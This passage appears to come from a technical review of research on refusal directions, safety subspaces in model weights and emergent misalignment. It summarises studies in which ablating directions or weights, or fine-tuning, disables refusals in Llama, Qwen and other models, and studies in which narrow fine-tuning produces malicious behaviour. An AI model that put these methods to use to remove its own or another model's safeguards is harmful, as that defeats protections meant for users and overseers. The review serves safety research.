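Teo and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For linear functions of normally distributed inputs, they bound this complexity by a multiple of √(D/N), where D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of examples, so quadrupling D doubles the bound. But a greater capacity to fit random labels doesn't mean that a model represents safety along one direction, and it could equally make a misleading direction easier to find.

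One proposed defence narrows the activations, which reportedly makes models more resistant to steering. A version of this defence also fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests, so comparing it with a model that had the same training but no narrow layer would help isolate the effect of width.

Other evidence suggests that refusal involves more directions in larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones, and suggested that wider residual streams have more room for distinct refusal directions. Winninger found single-direction ablation less effective in the larger Qwen3 models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of width. In the earlier example with a sum, how large a cone can be depends on how far the signal is above the threshold for refusal, not on width. Arditi and colleagues also found that removing one direction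 worked in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, which is evidence against a simple rule that larger models use more directions.

### Whether low dimension comes from safety or from the data

Whether researchers find one direction or several depends partly on what they measure. If they record only whether a model refuses, a single number, the log-odds of refusal, can describe how likely refusal is. Finding one direction that shifts this number doesn't show that the model represents only one reason to refuse. Joad and colleagues produced varied styles of refusal, which suggests that it represents several.

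The directions found also depend on the training data. Pan and colleagues found a component that matched the stock phrasing of one jailbreak in their training set, and they expect more varied data to increase the number of dimensions. They also tested harmful requests rewritten to avoid the words most associated with refusal. After training on 80 examples of each jailbreak, the model still answered 42% of the rewritten requests, compared with at most 12% for four other jailbreaks. Some of the directions that safety training adds may therefore track familiar wording rather than harm.

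Repetitive data can't be the whole explanation, though. Base models already distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training could connect this distinction to refusal with a small change. The change would then be low-dimensional even if the refusals varied in wording.

Separating these explanations would require training copies of one base model on the same requests, varying the wording of the refusals in some copies and the reasons for refusing in others. If only the wording affected the dimension, low dimension would mainly reflect how developers write refusals. If the dimension stayed low in every copy, it would more likely come from a distinction the base model had already learned.

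## Whether the weights hold a safety part separate from general ability

A refusal direction describes a model's activations, but safety training changes its weights. If some weights served only safety, developers could protect them while adapting the model to a new task. Several methods assume roughly this separation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one of them, SafeLoRA, which subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference as a safety subspace. If a later weight update fits this subspace too poorly, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it.

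The main evidence for a separate safety part comes from removing pieces of finished models, and the main evidence against it comes from filtering the updates that models receive in later training.

### Removing components from Llama 2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the smallest part of a model that contributes only to safety. Their spectral method, ActSVD, works on one weight matrix W at a time. It collects the inputs X that the matrix receives while the model writes refusals, with one column per token, and decomposes the matrix's outputs:

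WX = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂, … are directions in W's output, ordered by how much of the output on refusals lies along each. The part of W whose output lies along u₁ is u₁u₁ᵀW, so subtracting it from W amounts to directional ablation of that matrix's output. Wei and colleagues call each such part a "rank".

The largest components during refusals aren't necessarily specific to safety, because a refusal is also ordinary English text. Suppose a layer's output has three entries, with typical sizes of 10, 3 and 0 during refusals and 10, 0 and 4 during ordinary answers. The top component for refusals is the first entry, which ordinary answers rely on just as much.

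To set such components aside, Wei and colleagues ran ActSVD again on ordinary instructions and answers. Let Πˢ be the projection onto the leading directions for refusals and Πᵘ the projection onto the leading directions for ordinary answers. They then subtracted from W the matrix

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

The example uses two leading directions for each kind of text. Πˢ keeps the first and second entries, and I − Πᵘ removes the first and third. Only the second entry remains, so subtracting ΔW changes refusals but not ordinary answers.

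The separation is less clean when the directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose refusals lie along (0.8, 0.6) and ordinary answers along (1, 0). For an ordinary output of (10, 0), Πˢ gives (6.4, 4.8), and I − Πᵘ reduces that to (0, 4.8). Subtracting this from the original output leaves (10, −4.8). The first entry is unchanged, but the second is no longer zero. The projection guarantees only that the edit won't change an output's component along the directions set aside.

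Llama-2-7B-chat originally averaged 0.58 accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing only the top safety component, out of 4,096, cut this to 0.38. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the benchmarks offer two options and three offer four, so the model had lost nearly all the ability these tests measure. Removing safety components orthogonal to the utility ones left accuracy at 0.58 but raised the harmful compliance rate from about zero to 0.71. Under two kinds of adversarial attack, the rates were 0.97 and 0.91.

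Wei and colleagues found the same pattern for individual weights, which they call "neurons". Removing the weights with the highest safety scores cut accuracy to about 0.35. When they spared the weights that also matter for ordinary answers, removing less than 3% of the weights raised harmful compliance close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5. The 0.5 threshold is fairly loose, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two fifths of the model's accuracy above chance.

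These results are good evidence that some components of Llama 2 matter much more for refusal than for the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that general ability survives, because multiple-choice tests don't show whether the model can still write well. The compliance rates come from phrase matching on 100 requests, which would count some damaged text as compliance. The main text compares the chosen components with those chosen by other rankings, but not with random components of the same size. It reports random removal only in a separate experiment on the weights least important for safety, where removing 10% of the weights at random lowered accuracy to below 0.5 and also weakened safety.

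Wei and colleagues also compared the leading components for safety and utility in each layer and found that they overlap less in the MLP blocks than in the attention layers. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) repeated the approach on the same model and found the effect concentrated in one type of MLP matrix, but they left random baselines to future work.

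All of these experiments used Llama 2 chat models. Wei and colleagues chose them because few strongly safety-trained models were publicly available, and warn that models trained differently might behave differently.

### What later models show

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, applied a related method to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 models. They mainly targeted the ability to write harmful answers rather than the tendency to refuse. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded the weights important for ordinary instructions, and set the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero.

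Removing about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. On harmful requests translated into other languages and combined with a role-playing prompt, three models' average harmfulness scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.15–0.34 to 0.002 or less. The effect was weaker in some other tests. On prompts containing 256 examples of harmful exchanges, Llama's score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal, and removing the weights before fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B this way lowered its score only from 0.22 to 0.15.

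The controls are better than in the Llama 2 study. Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, matched to the chosen ones in number and size within each matrix, and found almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmfulness, but less than removing the highest-scoring ones did. They also applied the method to factual knowledge and couldn't reduce it without a roughly proportional loss in the ability to write harmful answers, so the method doesn't separate every ability it targets.

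The separation is still incomplete. After the removal, Llama 3.1 8B refused 70% of harmless finance questions, up from 2%. Two Qwen models still answered most of them, but began 73% and 46% of their answers with an apology. General benchmarks would largely fail to detect this kind of damage.

Separability also depended on training. Orgad and colleagues tested many ways of removing weights and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without lowering accuracy on a trivia benchmark by more than 10 percentage points. They tested the models with refusal intact and, for the instruction-tuned models, also with refusal disabled. In both cases, they began each answer with a few compliant words for the model to continue.

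| Model | Reduction in harmfulness, refusal intact | Reduction in harmfulness, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 57% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pretrained | 47% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised training | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 98% | 94% |
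| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised training, removing the weights seems to have worked mostly by making OLMo refuse more, because the effect shrank when the model couldn't refuse. The large reductions after preference training suggest a deeper change. However, a limit of 10 points is generous for OLMo because its trivia accuracy was only about 44%. With a limit of 5 points and refusal disabled, the reductions were 83% after preference training and 73% after reinforcement learning. Orgad and colleagues say that identifying the cause would require a controlled training experiment.

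Model size also affected how well harmful answers could be separated from general ability. Among the Qwen2.5 models, separation failed at 1.5 billion parameters, worked at 7 billion but with a large loss of ability, and was best at 14 and 32 billion.

Later evidence on refusal is mixed. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 by removing selected weights, but this also damaged the models' understanding of harm. When they applied the Llama 2 study's approach to Qwen2.5 14B, the model wrote fluent but mistaken explanations, such as attributing the harm of cyberattacks to their high cost. The weights that support refusal in this model probably also help it explain harm.

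They also disabled refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with two different sets of weights, one about 2,600 times as large as the other, and report an overlap of 0.02%. Whether this is strong evidence that refusal has no unique location depends on how they calculated the overlap. If they divided the number of shared weights by the number of distinct weights in the two sets combined, as in their other comparisons, the overlap could be at most about 1/2,600, or 0.038%. An overlap of 0.02% would then mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

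### Filtering what a model learns later

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the assumption behind methods such as SafeLoRA. They studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their candidate safety subspace is the span of the top k left singular vectors of the alignment update, the difference between the aligned and base models' weights. If the columns of Uₖ are these vectors, the projection onto the subspace is

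Pₖ = UₖUₖᵀ

The researchers then trained the aligned model further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Each run produced a weight update Δ, and they kept only the part PₖΔ inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it would contain a larger share of the update from harmful answers than of the update from maths, and keeping only that part would preserve harmful learning better than maths learning.

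The study used two controls. Random-K chooses k singular vectors of the alignment update at random instead of taking the top k. Random takes the top k singular vectors of a random matrix of the same shape. Random-K tests whether the order of the singular values matters, and Random tests whether the alignment update matters at all.

Ponkshe and colleagues first measured the energy-kept ratio, the share of an update's squared size that the projection retains:

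|PₖΔ|² / |Δ|²

Here |Δ|² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. A random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions would retain a quarter of |Δ|² on average. The top alignment directions retained about the same share as random ones, for both useful and harmful updates. Harmful updates evidently don't concentrate in the directions that alignment changed most.

But the part of an update in the top directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part in other directions. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Accuracy was measured on school maths problems, and a language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

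| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after full update | Top quarter | Random-K quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Top quarter | Random-K quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
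| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general learning instead of safety. The table mostly supports this, since the top directions helped maths as well as harmful behaviour in four of the five models, but it doesn't show that the two effects are equal. Averaged over the five models, the top quarter preserved 29% of the gain in maths accuracy, compared with 19% for Random-K. For harmfulness, the figures were 37% and 17%. The advantage of the top directions was about twice as large for harmful learning, although the two scales aren't directly comparable and some differences in accuracy are only one percentage point.

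They also mixed harmful examples into the maths data, at 20% of the total, and tried to remove the harmful part of the resulting update by subtracting its component in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, with no extra reduction in harmfulness. If this holds generally, a filter based on these directions would reduce harmfulness mainly by undoing some of the training.

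In two Qwen models, scores on a broad set of exam questions stayed within about one percentage point across all the projections, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%, so general damage doesn't explain the results. Projecting one layer at a time also failed to separate safety from learning in any of the ten layers the researchers tried in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

An alignment update teaches a model more than safety, such as how to follow instructions, so the researchers also trained base models only on safe answers and repeated the analysis. This training didn't make the models very safe. Harmfulness in Llama 2 7B fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the version aligned by its developer, Meta. An update that improves safety so little may not be a good place to look for a safety subspace.

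### Comparing whole subspaces

A safety subspace could also exist outside the top alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing the leading directions of different updates. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, their overlap is

|Q₁ᵀQ₂|² / min(k₁, k₂)

It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Wei and colleagues used the same measure for safety and utility.

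Large subspaces overlap by chance, so the measure needs a baseline. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average squared component of k₁/d inside the first subspace. Adding this up over the k₂ vectors of a random second subspace gives k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives

max(k₁, k₂) / d

For subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, chance overlap is 400/4,096, or about 10%.

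Every pair of updates overlapped more than this baseline, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both would change that subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues treat this as a key finding, but it may partly reflect how they produced the updates. The useful and harmful updates both started from the aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's own, much longer training.

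The updates from training only on safe answers are harder to explain this way, because they overlapped most with the maths updates and much less with the harmful ones. This makes a simple safety subspace less likely, although the training had only a modest effect on safety.

The study applied the same measure to activations on maths problems and on two sets of harmful prompts. The maths activations sometimes overlapped more with the harmful ones than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. This shows that the largest sources of variation are shared, but it can't rule out a refusal direction. In the earlier example with chemistry and cooking, refusal accounted for only 3% of the variance, so the leading directions for harmful and harmless requests could be almost identical even though one small component controlled refusal.

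### Whether different datasets lead to the same region

Li and colleagues compared safety regions found with ten different datasets, and their results also bear on whether the weights hold a separate safety part. The overlap scores, where 1 means identical regions, differed considerably between methods.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without utility items |
|---|---|---|---|
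| SNIP | Weights whose removal most changes the loss on refusals | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Large weights with large inputs during refusals | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weight matrices active on harmful requests | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small add-on trained for safety | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The low overlap for NLSR may partly reflect differences between training runs, because each dataset requires its own trained add-on. The higher overlap for Wanda isn't necessarily evidence of a safety region either. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, and neither has to depend much on whether the text is a refusal. That would also explain why the overlap falls by about half when the researchers exclude items that matter for ordinary instructions.

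Requiring all ten searches to agree is also a strict test. Suppose a true safety region has 1,000 weights, and each search finds a random 950 of them plus 50 irrelevant weights that no other search selects. Any two searches would have an overlap of about 0.82, but all ten would share only about 599 of the 1,500 weights selected at least once, an overlap of 0.40. SNIP's range includes 0.40, so its scores don't rule out a fairly stable region that each search finds with some errors.

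There is better evidence that the regions depend on the data. Nine of the datasets used for SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B came from the same source. Adding the last of these nine to the comparison reduced the overlap without utility items by only 3.3%, but adding the method's original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content gave more similar regions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), but the correlation was weaker with SafeNeuron (0.12 to 0.28).

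Larger parts of a model, such as layers, may be more stable across datasets. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that the layers most sensitive to safety form a relatively stable pattern across datasets. Li and colleagues tested the method that selects these layers. In its first stage, activations on harmful and ordinary requests began to diverge at similar depths for all ten datasets. They couldn't reproduce the second stage, which is supposed to find the exact boundaries. In Llama 2, the upper boundary varied across datasets, and some datasets gave several candidates.

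Orgad and colleagues most strongly challenge the idea that each dataset identifies different weights. They selected weights using requests from one category of harm, excluding any that also belonged to a second category, then removed those weights and tested the model on the second category. Removing weights found with malware requests, for example, also greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights selected for different harms overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with those selected for trivia questions.

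These findings don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who studied weights that support refusals, while Orgad and colleagues studied weights that support harmful answers. The two studies also measured different kinds of agreement. Many weights can contribute to the same direction in the residual stream, so two searches might select different weights and still disable the same computation. Researchers could test this by removing the region found with one dataset and measuring refusals on the others. Li and colleagues recommend studying how overlap relates to safety behaviour, but they didn't do so themselves.

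### Whether the two sides conflict

Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished Llama 2 model and measured what it could still do. Ponkshe and colleagues left the model's existing weights in place and filtered what it learned in later training. Even if a safety part can be removed from a finished model separately from general ability, it may not be useful for filtering later training.

Suppose a model refuses when *ax* − *b* is above 0, where *x* is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Before safety training, *a* is 0 and *b* is 2, so the model never refuses. Safety training raises *a* to 4, so harmful requests score 2 and the model refuses them. Setting *a* back to 0 stops the refusals and affects nothing else, so an ablation study would find a separate safety part. But later training could also stop the refusals by raising *b* to 5, which lowers the score to −1. This update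 is perpendicular to the one made by safety training, so a filter that blocks changes to *a* wouldn't stop it.

Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights they had ranked most important for safety did not preserve Llama 2's refusals under further fine-tuning. Training can therefore undo refusal by changing weights other than those the model currently uses to refuse. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights, though changing a threshold, like b in the example, would have the same effect. Li and colleagues note that two other teams did preserve safety by freezing the regions they had identified, so the outcome may depend on which parts researchers freeze and how they train the model.

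Ponkshe and colleagues say that their claims are "compatible with the empirical success of activation steering methods". They accept that a particular model can have directions that strongly affect refusal. They dispute the stronger idea that there is a stable, low-dimensional subspace that encodes only safety and that developers can edit or protect without losing useful abilities. Their smallest subspace contained 1% of the available dimensions, about 40 directions in Llama 2 7B, so the experiments weren't designed to find a single direction.

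The two studies also agree about the largest components. In Llama 2, removing the top safety component destroyed general ability, and in all five models of the later study, the top directions of the alignment update weren't specific to safety. Wei and colleagues found a more specific part only after setting aside the components that matter for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't take this step before filtering. The most direct way to compare the two results would be to apply it to the alignment update, then repeat the tests with useful and harmful training.

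Entanglement may also depend on how developers train a model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the leading directions of safety updates with those of the model's original weights. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 when safety training could make only low-rank changes, compared with more than 0.4 when it could change all the weights. The study concludes that low-rank training creates a nearly orthogonal safety subspace, which would explain why such training harms general ability less. But random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, so low similarity doesn't show that the update is specific to safety. The comparison also leaves out the smaller components of the original weights, which can matter for general ability.

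*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general ability are entangled in the original weights, and tries to separate them by describing the weights in different coordinates. This could make safety easier to preserve during later training, even if the weights as normally stored have no separate safety part.

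## Other trained behaviours tested by ablation

Removing one direction stops almost all refusals in many chat models, but refusal may be unusually easy to remove because most refusals open with the same few words. Other trained behaviours take more varied forms. Researchers have run similar tests on models that give in to a user's objections, refuse political questions, decline questions they can't answer, or misbehave in many contexts after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

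### Giving in to pushback

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in five Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then objected by either simply doubting the answer, citing an expert, expressing distress or saying that other people disagreed. The study counts a "flip" when a model first answers correctly and then commits to a wrong answer.

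Aamir and Bin Adil computed each candidate direction as the difference in mean activations at the last token of the prompt between cases where the model flipped and cases where it didn't. They compared cases that shared a question so that the direction wouldn't simply distinguish hard questions from easy ones. A direction qualified if it predicted flips on new questions with an AUROC of at least 0.70 and outperformed directions fitted on shuffled labels.

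Only the three models with more than 3 billion parameters had a qualifying direction. Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction at every layer in two of them and postponed testing the third, Qwen 14B, to limit spending. As a negative control, they also removed the direction that had failed to qualify in Qwen 1.5B.

| Model | AUROC of direction | Flip rate before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
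|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

They conclude that removing a direction affects behaviour only if the direction predicts that behaviour well. The evidence for this is thin. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes −4.8, so the negative control doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, which is about one standard error. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes −4.8.

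The negative control is also a poor substitute for removing random directions, because it uses a different model, which may be less sensitive to any edit. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't remove random directions from Qwen 7B itself, which would have shown whether an arbitrary edit can also reduce flips by 4.8 points. Even if the whole effect is genuine, about three quarters of the flips remained.

The direction may also partly represent the kind of objection. Each question appeared once with each kind, so every comparison between a flip and a firm answer also compared two kinds of objection. To check this, Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a separate direction for each kind. In Qwen 7B, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, so they probably share something related to flipping.

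### Measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil list numerical precision as one of five choices that can change the results of a study like theirs. Models often run on 16-bit numbers to save memory, but switching from 32-bit to 16-bit changed the label of about one case in ten. Many of these changes may cancel out, but they could still obscure an effect of less than five points, so the study used 32-bit numbers throughout.

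Results can also depend on whether a model counts as giving in when it withdraws its answer without committing to another. Qwen 1.5B flipped on 37 questions after simple doubt but not distress, and on 15 after distress but not simple doubt, a distress-to-doubt ratio of 0.41. When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted withdrawn answers, the ratio rose to 1.47, so distress appeared more effective than simple doubt.

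Between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were reactions to the wording of the objections. Some objections didn't ask the model to reconsider, and when one claimed that the model's friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends.

The software for editing activations also made Llama 8B fall into repetition in 13% of its answers, compared with less than 1% when the same weights ran in ordinary software. The rate was the same with and without the ablation, so the repetition shouldn't bias the comparison, but the model in the ablation test wasn't behaving normally. The same problem could go unnoticed in a refusal study that uses such software.

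The remaining hazard is the threshold for chance results, which Aamir and Bin Adil set at two standard deviations above the average score with shuffled labels. They also searched 784 attention heads in Qwen 7B, and the best had an AUROC of 0.840. This was unlikely to be luck, because in 95% of shuffles the best of all 784 heads scored no more than 0.821. But the head still scored below its threshold of 0.924, because a few extreme scores had inflated the standard deviation. They recommend comparing the best score with real labels directly with the best scores from the shuffles.

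### Political refusal in Chinese models

Some Chinese models refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them with the government's position. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, uses this behaviour to separate two steps. The first is detection, in which a model's activations distinguish political questions from others. The second is routing, the learned process that turns this detection into a refusal, a slanted answer or a factual one.

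Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is weak evidence that a probe has detected political content. Frank trained probes on 24 political prompts and 24 matched controls, and they classified these prompts perfectly in all nine models tested. Probes also distinguished food from technology perfectly and could fit randomly shuffled labels, because 48 points in thousands of dimensions are easy to separate. A better test was to train the probe on five political subjects and test it on a sixth. In eight models, average accuracy at the best layer was 94–100%, while shuffled labels gave about 50% in a similar test.

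Yi-1.5-9B provides the clearest evidence for a separate routing step. Its activations distinguish political prompts, but it refused none of them in English and only 6% in Chinese. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 political prompts in English but refused 19% of those in Chinese. Detection is therefore not enough to produce refusal, which fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models can represent harm without refusing. These results don't show that routing is a distinct component inside the model, and Frank also describes it as an abstraction.

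Frank computed a political direction as the mean difference between the two sets of prompts and tested it in four models: Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, a 7B DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The operation was

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

Ordinary directional ablation has α = 1, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. If an activation has a component of 3 along v and α is 8, the new component is 3 − 24 = −21. This reverses the component and makes it seven times as large, which is closer to strong steering than to removal. In Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at α = 2 and disappeared at α = 8, so removing the component might not have stopped them.

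As controls, Frank applied the same operation to directions for sentiment and formality and to random directions, each at six layers. The results look less reassuring as numbers of prompts than as percentages:

| Model | Prompts | Refusals before any edit | Largest change with a control direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
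| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusal in every model, while no control changed it by more than 8.3 percentage points. But four of the models refused so few prompts to begin with that this comparison shows little. The DeepSeek model initially refused only two prompts, and a control changed that count by two. The 8.3-point change was an increase from three refusals to seven in Phi-4-mini, which Frank incorrectly describes as a change of one prompt.

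The result for Qwen3-8B also depends on the prompts. Ablating a direction fitted on Tiananmen questions reduced refusals of such questions from about 100% to zero. Ablating a direction fitted on eight political subjects reduced refusals on the larger set of 72 prompts only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. This is a drop of about four prompts, compared with up to two for the controls.

Stopping the refusals didn't make Qwen3-8B truthful. Of 96 responses after the intervention, 39% named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that political sensitivity and factual knowledge are entangled in this model, but such large values of α could also have damaged its recall. The other models did better, although many of their answers were accurate before the intervention. In a panel of 32 responses, only 17 were accurate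 afterwards, up from 15.

Measuring refusals can also miss political control altogether. On Chinese prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the time, while two newer Qwen3.5 models never refused outright but received the maximum score for repeating the government's position. Although the one language model that assigned these scores tended to flag political evasion more often than a human rater did, the fall in refusals clearly didn't mean that the models had become more open.

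### Declining to answer

A model may also decline to answer because a question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the necessary knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared these cases with refusals of unsafe requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B, with further tests in Llama-3.2-3B.

The experiment used pairs of prompts that differ only in whether there is a reason to decline. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one answer, but removing "2006" makes it ambiguous, because several films have that title. The pairs for gaps in knowledge replace a real name with an invented one, and the pairs for unsafe requests replace a harmful action with a harmless one. A mean-difference direction was computed from 64 pairs of each kind and tested on 128 others.

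The researchers then added or subtracted a fixed multiple of each direction, which is steering rather than ablation. At some middle layers of Qwen3-4B, subtracting a direction made the model decline less often, and adding it made the model decline questions it should have answered. This held for all three reasons for declining. In a single run, random vectors of the same length produced no clear change. This is a fair control for the size of the added vector, but it doesn't show what removing each direction would do.

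One direction doesn't serve all three reasons. The most effective directions had these cosines:

- ambiguity and missing knowledge: 0.16
- missing knowledge and safety: 0.19
- ambiguity and safety: 0.09

Two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these directions overlap somewhat. But even at a cosine of 0.19, one direction accounts for only about 4% of the other's squared length.

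The effects on behaviour also overlapped, but not equally. Steering with the ambiguity direction affected answers about invented names but not unsafe requests, while the other two directions each affected all three kinds of question. For instance, subtracting the safety direction made the model invent an actress for a fictional role instead of saying it didn't know. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because the similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering. The model might be closer to changing its decision on some questions than on others. Joad and colleagues likewise found that different kinds of refusal had distinct directions with overlapping effects.

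### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that a shared direction underlies it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that Soligo's team used a mean difference in activations to find a direction that could induce or reduce the misbehaviour. Directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another.

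*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports related evidence from GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to identify 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered with each one. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

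Choosing the best of 1,000 features could exaggerate the effect, so a comparison with random features is important. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared features selected by their meaning with random ones in three other models, drawing both from the same set of 200 that had shifted during fine-tuning. Adding the selected features produced misaligned but coherent answers 2.2–4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.06–0.20% for the random ones. This is a stronger control than an arbitrary direction, but it doesn't show whether subtracting random features would also suppress misbehaviour in fine-tuned models, as subtracting the toxic persona feature did in GPT-4o.

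Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested ablation in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. They computed a direction as the mean difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing it from one band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left the rate near 22%. Removing the computed direction at every layer reduced the rate to 3.1%, but the model also became less coherent. Since the measure counts only coherent answers as misaligned, the loss of coherence may account for part of the larger drop.

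Drake and Eberstadt also took a misalignment direction found with insecure code and removed it from the same medical-advice model. This didn't eliminate the misbehaviour, which suggests that the direction that matters depends on the training data. Li and colleagues found a more striking case in a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned and coherent answers |
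|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own misalignment direction | 1.3% |
| Misalignment direction from the insecure-code model | 15.3% |

A shared direction should have reduced the rate in both cases. The experiment had no random control, so the increase could be specific to the insecure-code direction or a more general effect of editing this model. The increase also makes the drop from 4.5% to 1.3% harder to interpret, because removing the wrong direction changed the rate much more.

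The format of the training data explains some of the disagreement about whether the direction is shared. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04. Li and colleagues also rewrote the medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it. The resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the one from the original advice. The directions from the advice datasets may therefore be similar partly because the datasets share a question-and-answer format.

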